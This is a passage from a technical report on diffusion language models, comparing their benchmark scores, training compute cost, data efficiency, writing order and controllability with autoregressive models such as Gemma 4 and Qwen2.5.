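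Errors may build up over a long answer, because the system can't change a canvas after finishing it. Diffusion answers averaged 6,445 tokens, or about 25 canvases, on AIME, and 883 tokens on GSM8K. But length alone doesn't explain the losses, because LiveCodeBench answers were even longer, at 7,534 tokens, and diffusion lowered scores only slightly there.

### What the comparison leaves open

Since both modes use the same weights, a difference in stored knowledge can't explain the gap between them. But the comparison still doesn't show what diffusion could achieve under better conditions. Google DeepMind gives several reasons for DiffusionGemma's lower scores:

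- It learned most of what it knows as an autoregressive model, with no pretraining by diffusion.
- The first stage of the conversion was fairly short, to save computation.
- The second stage aimed for very fast writing, at some cost in quality.
- The network, the training settings and the mix of data all came from Gemma 4, and may not suit diffusion.

The model's answers are also shorter, averaging 4,001 tokens across seven benchmarks when generated by diffusion and 5,184 when generated left to right, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4. Longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems, so the shorter answers may explain some of the performance gap. More denoising steps would recover little of it, because the finished model improves little beyond 48 steps per canvas.

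These explanations are plausible, but Google DeepMind did not test them separately. Models built in other ways provide some evidence on each.

### Training from scratch

In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained iLLaDA, a masked diffusion model with about 8 billion parameters and two-way attention throughout. They trained it on 12 trillion tokens without starting from an autoregressive model, then compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 autoregressive model trained on 18 trillion tokens.

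| Benchmark | iLLaDA, base | Qwen2.5, base | iLLaDA, post-trained | Qwen2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam in many subjects) | 74.8% | 71.9% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 81.9% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 38.4% | 41.1% | 56.7% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.0% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 84.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 57.8% | 63.6% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Average, including other tests | 63.9% | 63.3% | 67.1% | 77.1% |

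The iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 base models performed about equally overall. iLLaDA did better on MMLU and two tests of general reasoning, and Qwen2.5 did better on code and harder mathematics. The original LLaDA, which was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, averaged only 51.1% on the same tests. Much of the earlier gap between diffusion and autoregressive models therefore probably came from differences in the amount and quality of training.

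Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully matched, since the two models learned from different text. The result still shows that a diffusion model can acquire broad knowledge and basic reasoning without inheriting them from an autoregressive model, but not that diffusion pretraining produces a better reasoner.

### Reinforcement learning

After post-training, iLLaDA fell ten points behind Qwen2.5, with the largest gaps in mathematics and code. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the difference to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had. That is a reasonable guess, because reinforcement learning works well on problems whose answers a program can check. But the models' other post-training also differed, and nobody has yet reported iLLaDA's results on the same tests after reinforcement learning.

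Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to diffusion models. It usually relies on the probability a model gave its own answer, and for a masked diffusion model, researchers often have only a bound on that probability. They have developed several methods to get around this, which Nie and colleagues expect to work on iLLaDA.

In DiffusionGemma's second training stage, Google DeepMind combined rewards with training to write in fewer steps. The stage raised the average of the model's GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench scores by about 10 points, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rewards. It also nearly halved the length of the model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning often makes autoregressive models reason for longer. DiffusionGemma therefore became faster but lost some of the benefit of long reasoning.

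### Continuous diffusion

*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a different kind of diffusion helps. Its Sigma models, from Nvidia, represent each token by 16 numbers and refine these numbers in blocks of 32 tokens. Training started from autoregressive weights and used more than 300 billion further tokens. Sigma has the same network as Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, Nvidia's masked diffusion model, and its training data came from the same source, so comparing the two is close to a matched comparison.

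The table shows the average scores of the 8-billion-parameter base models on two mathematics and four coding benchmarks.

| Model | Left to right | By diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive starting model | 69.8% | – |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Sigma | 67.5% | 71.2% |

Sigma did better when generating by diffusion than from left to right, the opposite of DiffusionGemma's result. However, its best average required 256 denoising steps for each block of 32 tokens, or eight steps per token. With 32 steps per block, the average was 70.2%. Yang and colleagues also chose some of the sampling settings using scores on benchmarks in this set, which may have raised Sigma's results slightly.

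Similar scores can therefore come from very different amounts of computation. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends that researchers always report the number of steps, the hardware and the time taken.

Left-to-right generation still scored higher on competition mathematics. Among the 3-billion-parameter models trained to follow instructions, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems from left to right and 16.7% by diffusion, while Sigma solved 13.7% by diffusion. The first two scores are seven and five problems out of 30, so the difference could easily be chance, although DiffusionGemma's results point in the same direction.

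### Mercury 2 and LLaDA2.1

In Google DeepMind's tests, two other diffusion models did better on AIME than DiffusionGemma: Inception's Mercury 2, set to high reasoning effort, and the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1, in its speedy mode.

| Benchmark | Mercury 2 | LLaDA2.1 | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 91.7% | 80.0% | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.2% | 68.7% | 73.2% | 82.3% |
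| LiveCodeBench | 79.4% | 39.4% | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| BigBench EH | 48.9% | – | 47.6% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 96.5% | 45.0% | 96.3% | 96.7% |

Mercury 2 outscored Gemma 4 on AIME and LiveCodeBench, so diffusion models can do well at mathematics and programming. Mercury 2 scored much lower than Gemma 4 on GPQA Diamond and BigBench EH. Gemma 4 also led on two private Google tests, by 87.2% to 82.7% in mathematics and by 96.3% to 79.1% in programming. Inception has not published Mercury 2's size, so we can't tell how much of any difference comes from diffusion.

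LLaDA2.1 solved 80% of AIME problems but only 45% of GSM8K problems, which should be easier. The low GSM8K score seems more likely to come from a problem with the answer format or test set-up than from poor arithmetic, so the model's other scores in this table may also be unreliable.

All these models are far behind the strongest public models of late 2026. AIME is a competition for school students, whereas the strongest models now contribute to mathematical research. But diffusion models have not yet reached the scale of the leading autoregressive models, so this gap is weak evidence about diffusion itself.

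### The cost of training

One reason for the difference in scale is that diffusion models seem to need more computation than left-to-right models to learn the same amount. Dieleman cites a figure of 64 times as much for an early continuous diffusion model, and a later study put it at 16 times for masked diffusion. People often quote the second figure as a reason not to train large diffusion models from scratch.

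Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured the penalty again in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, using about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. For each type of diffusion model, they measured how well it could predict unseen text with a fixed amount of computation, then worked out how much computation an autoregressive model needs to predict equally well. The penalty is the diffusion model's computation divided by the autoregressive model's.

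| Type of diffusion model | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored as in the earlier study | 17.8 |
| The same models, scored in the order they write | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, with separate networks for finished and unfinished text | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, with separate networks | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, with separate networks | 3.0 |

The first reduction comes only from fairer scoring. The earlier method scored a model on filling in tokens in random orders, but real decoders usually fill in the most confident predictions first. The other reductions come from changes to the models. Smaller blocks help because they make a model more autoregressive. Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

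*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* suggests two reasons for the penalty. A diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens in many orders, while an autoregressive model learns only one. A masked diffusion model also learns only from the hidden tokens in a text, about half of the total on average, while an autoregressive model learns from nearly every token.

It is uncertain whether the penalty persists in much larger models. Wang and colleagues cite a penalty of 23 for uniform diffusion, which starts from random tokens. But *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that uniform diffusion improves faster with added computation than other kinds of diffusion, and suggests that it could eventually overtake autoregressive training. That prediction is based on models of 25 to 570 million parameters.

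The penalty also doesn't translate directly into benchmark scores. iLLaDA matched Qwen2.5's base model after training on fewer tokens, though differences in the training text may explain this.

### Scarce data

Diffusion looks better when computation is plentiful but text is limited, so models train on the same text many times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 models of each kind, trained on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 on new text (lower is better) after 50 passes over the training text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes. After a single pass, the autoregressive model was far ahead, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65 for the diffusion model.

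The computation at which diffusion catches up grew quickly with the amount of text:

C ∝ U^2.174

C is the computation needed to reach the crossover, and U is the number of different tokens. Ten times as much text therefore requires about 150 times as much computation. The advantage may matter in fields with little text, but a developer with trillions of tokens would probably never reach the crossover.

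*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reports the same effect at a larger scale. In one experiment, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, were trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code repeated about 150 times, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding benchmarks. In another, a diffusion model trained on one billion tokens repeated 480 times scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 41% for an autoregressive model. The paper estimates that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training computation as autoregressive ones to reach their best performance.

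But the advantage may come from how diffusion models are trained rather than how they generate text. Each time a diffusion model is trained on a text, different words are hidden, which makes the text harder to memorise. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, gave autoregressive models similar protection against memorisation. All their models had 0.6 billion parameters and were trained for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens.

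| Training method | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, standard | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with some input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, with a stronger penalty on large weights | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, with parts of the network randomly switched off | 51.3% |

Gao and colleagues found that hiding input tokens gave the autoregressive model almost all of diffusion's advantage, and that two standard ways to prevent memorisation worked even better. In similar experiments in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, hiding tokens or switching off parts of the network helped autoregressive models, but they still performed worse than diffusion models. The two papers used different amounts of text and different model sizes, which may explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave the extra protection against memorisation only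 to the autoregressive models, and diffusion might have gained more from further training.

Other results support the idea that variety in training matters most. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, an autoregressive model trained to predict text in 16 different orders came close to diffusion's loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter autoregressive model on 75 million tokens. With standard training, the loss fell to 4.015 after 16 passes over the data and then rose. The lowest loss dropped to 3.805 when they replaced some input tokens with random ones, sometimes reversed the text, and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead. The model still generated text from left to right, so developers can get at least some of the benefit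 of diffusion training without giving up autoregressive generation.

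## Does freedom to write in any order help?

Writing in any order helps most on logic puzzles, where the easiest step can be anywhere, and when a model has to state its answer before its reasoning. On ordinary math and programming tasks, diffusion models usually do about as well or better when they write roughly left to right.

Writing in any order could help in two ways. A left-to-right model chooses each token before it has written what follows, whereas a diffusion model can adjust an early sentence to suit a later one in the same block of text. A diffusion model can also fill in the easy parts first and use them to work out the hard ones, as people do with a crossword.

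### Answering before reasoning

The problem on which DiffusionGemma changed its answer from −1 to −25 illustrates the first advantage. The prompt asked for the answer before the working, so Gemma 4 had to guess and then correct itself, whereas DiffusionGemma revised its answer while generating the working, in five denoising steps.

Google DeepMind switched off both models' separate reasoning for this example. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 could work out the answer before starting its reply and then put −25 first. The handicap therefore matters only when a model has to answer without reasoning first, for instance because a program expects a format that begins with the answer.

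Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested this situation on 1,000 problems. In each problem, the model had to find three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and put them into a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Model and order of writing | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
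| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaDA, most confident token first (its usual rule) | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, largest lead over the second choice first | 74.7% | 60.0% |

LLaDA was almost twice as accurate as Qwen when both models had to give the answer before reasoning. But only about 10 points of the 28-point gap came from LLaDA's freedom to write in any order, because it still scored 47.2% when it had to write from left to right. Letting Qwen reason first helped far more than switching to a diffusion model.

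LLaDA's usual rule helps because the model is less confident about harder answers, so the decoder leaves them until later. It settled the answer after about 10 of 256 steps for X + Y + Z, 63 for (X + Y) × Z, and 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. LLaDA still solved only 1 of 109 problems with the last formula. The rule also worked poorly for X + Y − Z, where producing the answer seemed about as easy as finding the numbers. LLaDA settled the answer too soon, and accuracy stalled at about 55%.

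Diffusion models differ in how much accuracy they lose when asked to give the answer first. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, asking for the answer first cut Qwen's accuracy by 67% in relative terms and LLaDA's by only a few percent. Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights, lost 46%. Yu and colleagues suggest that it inherited some of Qwen's dependence on order.

### Sudoku and zebra puzzles

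In a Sudoku, some empty cells have only one possible digit, while others depend on cells that are still empty. The easy cells are in different places in each puzzle, so no fixed order suits every puzzle.

In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained a small masked diffusion model on Sudoku and compared three rules for choosing which cell to fill next: a random cell, the cell whose most likely digit had the highest probability, or the cell with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely digits.

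Suppose that in one cell the model gives 3 a probability of 0.50 and 7 a probability of 0.48. In another, it gives 5 a probability of 0.45 and no other digit more than 0.10. The second rule picks the first cell, where two digits are almost equally likely, while the third rule picks the second cell, where 5 is much more likely than any other digit.

The researchers also tested the models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, who owns which pet, and so on.

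| Method | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no help with order | 9.73% | – | 80.31% |
| Autoregressive, trained on a helpful order | 87.18% | 32.57% | 91.17% |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion, largest lead first | 89.49% | 49.88% | 98.3% |

One diffusion model solved from 7% to 89% of the ordinary Sudokus, depending only on the rule for choosing the order. Being able to write in any order therefore helps little without a good rule.

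The fairest comparison is with the autoregressive model that learned from solutions in a helpful order. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) describes such a model, trained on text that lists the cells in the order a solving program fills them. The model was about as accurate as a network designed for Sudoku. As on the star graphs, changing the order of the training text removes most of the left-to-right model's disadvantage.

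Diffusion still had an advantage in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The diffusion model chose a good order from its own probabilities, without seeing a solver's order, and had about 6 million parameters compared with the autoregressive model's 42 million. It also did better on harder Sudokus, which need strategies missing from the training puzzles or a search that undoes earlier choices. The researchers think it learned more from each puzzle because its training covers many more patterns of missing cells.

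Being able to revise a Sudoku isn't enough for a general-purpose diffusion model to solve it. DiffusionGemma solved none at first, although it used an average of 40.65 of its 48 possible denoising steps. After Google DeepMind fine-tuned it on Sudoku, it solved 84.4% and used an average of 10.72 steps. This result doesn't show how much diffusion contributed, because there was no comparison with Gemma 4 fine-tuned on the same puzzles.

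### Writing too far ahead

In mathematics problems, a sentence usually depends on the ones before it, and filling in later words early can do harm. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, separated the effect of writing ahead from the effect of writing several tokens at once. They let the decoder choose among 128 or 256 positions and compared four methods. The decoder either filled the positions it was most confident about, wherever they were, or worked from the leftmost gap, and it wrote either one token or several per step.

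The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. LLaDA appears twice because the researchers tried two prompts.

| Model | Anywhere, one | Anywhere, several | From the left, one | From the left, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 3B | 79.7% | 79.1% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B | 86.7% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 82.0% | 79.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| LLaDA 8B, first prompt | 49.9% | 50.6% | 71.9% | 71.6% |
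| LLaDA 8B, second prompt | 36.2% | 35.5% | 82.2% | 82.3% |

Across the models and settings, working from the left raised accuracy by 3 to 46 points, while writing several tokens at once lowered it by at most two. Mismatches between words chosen together were therefore a minor problem here, probably because the decoder normally wrote several tokens at once only if each had a probability of at least 0.9.

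Working from the left also slowed generation only slightly. The number of tokens per pass fell by at most 8%, because most tokens became predictable only when they were close to the leftmost gap.

In one answer, a model wrote "miles" before settling on the number that precedes it. The most damaging token to write early was the end-of-text marker. When no token reached the confidence threshold of 0.9, the decoder filled the position with the highest confidence, often by placing an end marker far ahead. The rest of the answer then had to fit in the space before that marker.

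These forced choices made up 11% to 35% of all tokens, but they started 61% to 72% of the failures that left-to-right writing avoided. To test whether the choices caused the failures, Makarov and colleagues reran failed answers from two of the models with a single step changed. The share of answers repaired was 7 to 39 percentage points higher when they changed the step where an answer first departed from the left-to-right version than when they changed a similar earlier step.

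The largest losses came from letting models choose among far more positions than usual. With their default settings, which allow a choice among 8 or 32 positions, all the models scored within about two points of left-to-right writing. Many diffusion models therefore already avoid most of this harm by tightly limiting which positions they can fill next.

A model can also fix its final answer too early, even when the answer comes last in the text. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 1,069 GSM8K questions in *Answer First, Reason Later*. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the model fixed its answer before most of the reasoning in 24.5% of responses, compared with 15.9% without the phrase. Restricting the model to filling in the 16 positions nearest the leftmost gap raised accuracy with the step-by-step prompt from 74.3% to 83.2%.

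In a more controlled test, Yeom and colleagues gave each question four possible answers and reserved one position for the letter of the model's choice. They prevented the model from filling that position for about half of the generation. For comparison, they did the same with one position in the reasoning. LLaDA's accuracy was 90.0% when the answer was delayed and 87.5% when a reasoning token was delayed. Dream's accuracy was 69.7% and 55.8%, respectively. Confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to when a model has done enough reasoning to answer.

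### Postponing hard choices

Generation order also affects how much a model's answers vary across attempts at the same problem. Suppose one decoder always solves the same half of a set of problems, while another has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The first does better on a single attempt. But after ten attempts at each problem, the second will have solved 99.4% of them on average, while the first will still have solved only half. This matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

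*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with one attempt at each problem, diffusion models that could write in any order did about as well as those writing left to right, and often better. With many attempts, the models solved more problems writing left to right. When LLaDA made 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing left to right and 0.6% only when free to write in any order.

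Their explanation is that the models postpone hard choices. Words such as "Therefore" and "Since" often decide where an argument goes next, and the model is usually uncertain about them. A left-to-right model has to choose one as soon as it reaches that position, so different attempts can follow different lines of reasoning. A model that can write in any order leaves a gap there and fills in easier words first. By the time it returns to the gap, the text on both sides may allow only one connecting word.

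Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, blame something else for most of the lost variety. LLaDA's usual decoder draws a token for every open position and keeps only the one with the highest probability. An unusual token survives only if no other position has drawn a more probable one. In the simplest case, where all positions have the same probabilities and don't affect one another,

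P(keeping a token other than the favourite) = (1 − c)ᵐ

Here c is the probability of the most likely token at each position, and m is the number of open positions. If c is 0.6, drawing a token at a single position gives a less likely token 40% of the time. With ten open positions, the decoder keeps a less likely token only about 0.01% of the time.

Jeon and colleagues changed the decoder to choose the position where the model was most confident and only then draw a token there. Over many attempts, it solved about as many problems as left-to-right generation, even though it still postponed uncertain positions, so postponement can't be the main cause of the loss. When they also made the decoder start at the most uncertain position, it solved more problems than left-to-right generation. Training on these more varied attempts improved all three reinforcement learning methods they tried.

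A compromise is to let the model fill any position where it is confident, and fill the leftmost gap when it isn't confident about any of them. *Fork-dLLM* (2026) reports that, when the model gets many attempts, this method performs as well as left-to-right writing with one-third to one-half as many passes through the network. Ni and colleagues used left-to-right writing only during reinforcement learning. Their version of LLaDA scored 89.1% on GSM8K and could still write several tokens at once after that training.

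### Which tasks gain?

DiffusionGemma can write the tokens within a canvas in any order, but it tends towards left to right on most kinds of text. Asaria and colleagues measured the correlation between a token's position and the step at which the model first accepted it. Strict left-to-right writing would give a correlation of 1, and no relation would give 0.

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Writing programs from a description | 0.60 |
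| School mathematics | 0.51 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 |
| Completing programs | 0.43 |
| JSON | −0.04 |

These are averages over 20 prompts per task, with five runs each. The model often accepts many tokens in one step, so their order within the step is unknown.

JSON is a format for data with labelled fields. Its brackets and labels are predictable wherever they appear, which is probably why their position hardly matters. The benefit here seems to be speed. In an example from Google DeepMind, DiffusionGemma finished a JSON answer in two or three steps. In Asaria and colleagues' test, it was no better than Gemma 4 at producing valid JSON, since both did so every time.

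Settling the confident parts first works best if the model's confidence is a sign that it is right. For DiffusionGemma, this was true in mathematics but not in factual recall. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect mathematics answer, the model was more confident in the correct one about 75% of the time. For factual questions the figure was 47%, no better than chance. The samples contained only 24 wrong mathematics answers and 9 wrong factual ones, so both figures are rough. But they suggest that being free to write in any order won't help a model choose between a true date and a false one.

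Writing ahead is safer when a model can revise its tokens. Makarov and colleagues also froze each DiffusionGemma token as soon as the sampler accepted it, and average accuracy on four tasks fell from 94.3% to 91.5%. Freezing only the tokens written ahead of a gap lowered accuracy to 92.0%, while freezing only those written at the leftmost gap lowered it to 93.8%. The losses from writing ahead in models that can't revise therefore probably overstate the risk for models that can.

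Left-to-right order still works better for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model predicted text better when they revealed the tokens from left to right, with a loss of 3.17, than in a random order, with a loss of 3.25. A free order helps most clearly on tasks such as Sudoku, where a good order differs from the order on the page and varies between problems. It also helps when the format puts the answer first, but an autoregressive model can avoid that problem by reasoning before it replies.

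## Are diffusion language models easier to control and to inspect?

Diffusion makes it easier to impose certain properties on a text, such as a particular sentence structure, without retraining the model. But autoregressive models follow ordinary instructions at least as well as diffusion models do. DiffusionGemma does more of its computation in a form that people can't read directly, yet it seems to be about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

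Controlling a language model means getting output with a stated property, such as a particular format, length, topic or tone, the inclusion of certain words, or the absence of abuse. Developers can train a model to follow instructions, restrict which tokens it may choose, or steer its predictions as it generates text. Diffusion affects steering most, because steering can still change every position on the canvas.

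### Steering each denoising step

The usual way to steer a diffusion model is guidance, which adjusts the model's predictions at every denoising step. One form of guidance uses a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely a text is to have the desired property:

p_guided(x) ∝ p(x) × p(property | x)ᵞ

Here p(x) is the model's own probability for a token, p(property | x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text will have the property if the model chooses that token, and γ is the strength of the guidance. ∝ means "is proportional to".

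Suppose a user wants a positive restaurant review, and the model has to fill the gap in "The food was ___". The model gives "bland" a probability of 0.6, "great" 0.2 and "fine" 0.2. The classifier estimates the chance of a positive review at 0.05 with "bland", 0.9 with "great" and 0.5 with "fine". Multiplying each word's two probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1 raises the probability of "great" from 0.2 to 0.58. If γ is 2, the probability rises to 0.76.

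Classifier-free guidance does without the second program. The model makes one prediction with the instruction and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

p_guided(x) ∝ p(x | instruction)ᵞ / p(x)ᵞ⁻¹

If "great" and "bland" each have a probability of 0.5 with the instruction, and probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 without it, setting γ to 2 raises the probability of "great" to 0.75. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that one network can make predictions both with and without the instruction if developers randomly omit it during training.

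Neither formula requires diffusion, since a system can reweight the next token of an autoregressive model in the same way. But a classifier guiding an autoregressive model has to predict from the opening words whether the finished text will have the property, while one guiding a diffusion model can score a rough draft of the whole text, which later steps can still change.

The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a shortcut for models that write in blocks, in which the classifier scores each position in a draft separately to save computation. The classifier could then misjudge a phrase such as "not bad", in which two negative words together have a positive meaning.

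Strong guidance can also make the output unnatural. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of designing a molecule that binds to a target. With too little guidance, the molecule looks natural but doesn't bind, while too much can produce one that chemists couldn't make. They report that diffusion usually balances naturalness and the desired property better than autoregressive generation does. Guidance works especially well with remasking or random tokens, because the model can keep revising its choices.

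The best guidance strength depends on the task and can change during generation. Zhou and Van de Cruys (*Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller that chose among 13 strengths as LLaDA generated text. Rewarded only for the finished text, the controller learned a different pattern for each of three tasks: using given keywords, rewriting a sentence to a given length and changing a sentence's sentiment. On all three, it balanced control and quality better than a fixed strength did.

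Users can also guide a text towards two classes at once, towards either of two, or away from one, using the method in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues, 2026). The method keeps a running estimate of the probability that the unfinished text belongs to a class. Suppose half of all texts are about sport, and a model gives "goal" a probability of 0.04 when asked for sport and 0.025 when given no topic. Choosing "goal" then multiplies the estimate by 0.04/0.025, or 1.6, raising it from 50% to 80%. A person can follow the estimate during generation and see which words changed it.

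### Diffusion-LM and sentence structure

The best-known early evidence for easier control comes from a small model. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, trained a continuous diffusion model with 80 million parameters on 50,000 restaurant reviews. Because its drafts consist of numbers, a classifier can indicate which small changes would make the desired property more likely. At each of 200 denoising steps, the system made three such changes, increasing

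λ log p(draft) + log p(property | draft)

The first term rewards fluent text, the second rewards text with the desired property, and λ sets their relative weight. Li and colleagues found that the first term was essential for readable sentences.

The table compares Diffusion-LM with FUDGE, which steers an autoregressive model by reweighting its next-token probabilities, and with GPT-2 models fine-tuned separately for each task. It shows how well the outputs met the requirements, based on 200 targets per task and 50 outputs per target. The fine-tuned models generated text by searching for a highly probable sentence instead of sampling one.

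| Requirement | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a given detail, such as a five-star rating | 69.9% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Follow a sequence of word types, such as pronoun, verb, noun | 27.0% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Match a full sentence structure | 17.9% | 86.0% | 76.4% |
| Put a certain kind of phrase at given positions | 54.2% | 93.8% | 54.4% |
| Come within two words of a given length | 46.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

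Diffusion-LM did much better than FUDGE on every task that involved structure. Once FUDGE made a mistake, its classifier gave every continuation a low probability of success, so it provided little guidance. In one example, Diffusion-LM made a phrase one word too long but dropped a conjunction, so the rest of the sentence still matched the required structure. A fine-tuned model made a phrase one word too short, and the rest of its sentence stayed misaligned.

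However, the fine-tuned models matched or beat Diffusion-LM on three of the five tasks and produced more fluent text on all five. The advantage of steering is that developers don't have to retrain the language model for each new requirement, though they may still need to train a classifier.

Steering also made requirements easier to combine. When a sentence had to mention a given detail and match a full structure, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8% on the detail and 74.8% on the structure. Two fine-tuned models combined scored 61.7% and 29.2%, though their text was again more fluent.

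These results show that steering can control the structure of text better in a diffusion model than in an autoregressive model of similar age and size. They are weak evidence about current chatbots, which can follow many new instructions without a classifier or further training. Even without steering, Diffusion-LM took seven times as long as an autoregressive model to generate text.

### Filling a gap

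Diffusion seems well suited to filling a gap in the middle of a text, because the system can keep the known words unchanged while the model refines the rest. An ordinary left-to-right model can't use the text after the gap.

Li and colleagues tested this on short stories. Given the first sentence, "My dog loved tennis balls", and the last, "My dog had stolen every one and put it under there", Diffusion-LM generated the middle sentence "One day, I found all of my lost tennis balls underneath the bed". It scored 30.7 on an automatic measure of similarity to human answers, while two methods that adapted an ordinary left-to-right model during generation scored 7.9 and 10.7.

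A change to the training text removed most of this advantage. The researchers trained an autoregressive model on stories with the middle sentence moved to the end, so the model could read both surrounding sentences before writing the missing one. It scored 26.9 on the same measure, and human raters found no significant difference between its sentences and Diffusion-LM's. As with the star graphs, a left-to-right model could do the task once the information came in a helpful order.

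Diffusion remains more flexible when a text has several gaps in different places. But a plain masked model needs the number of tokens in each gap to be set in advance. Kuleshov and colleagues describe newer designs, such as Edit Flows and FlexMDM, that don't have this limit because they can insert tokens during generation.

### Obeying a grammar

Programs often need output in an exact format, such as code that compiles or data with particular fields. Developers can enforce this in autoregressive models with constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, a checker blocks every token that would make it impossible to finish the text in the required format. If a field must contain a number, for instance, the model can't begin it with a letter. The model's weights don't change, and any text it finishes is in a valid format.

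This method needs the beginning of the text to be complete, but a diffusion canvas has gaps. The decoder in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) therefore checks whether the gaps can be filled to produce a valid text. If brackets must match, for example, it can accept "(3 + ___ ))", because filling the gap with "(4" gives "(3 + (4))". But it should reject ")3 + ___", because nothing in the gap could match the first bracket.

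The method handles context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth, so it works for C++ code and JSON. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) notes that an earlier method for diffusion models, DINGO, handles only regular grammars, which can't describe unlimited nesting.

Continuous diffusion models need another approach, because their drafts aren't made of tokens until the end. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, built a system called Diffinity that calculates the probability that the current draft will turn into valid text. Suppose the only valid outputs are "cat" and "cut". The draft gives "c" a probability of 0.7 in the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third. The probability of a valid word is then

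0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.28

At each step, Diffinity changes the draft slightly to increase this number. It doesn't need a trained classifier, because it calculates the probability from the rules.

Kim and colleagues tested Diffinity on 70 JSON formats and 110 patterns for ordinary sentences, such as requiring a certain word in a certain place. Each text could be up to 64 tokens long. They ran Diffinity on Plaid, a continuous model with 1.3 billion parameters, and compared the results with those of GPT-2 Large under constrained decoding and LLaDA under DINGO. Another language model rated the fluency of the sentences that matched their patterns.

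| Method | Valid JSON | Sentences matching the pattern | Fluency out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with constrained decoding | 77.0% | 20.5% | 37.2 |
| LLaDA with DINGO | 63.3% | nearly 100% | about 4 |
| Diffinity | 68.4% | 92.9% | 35.8 |

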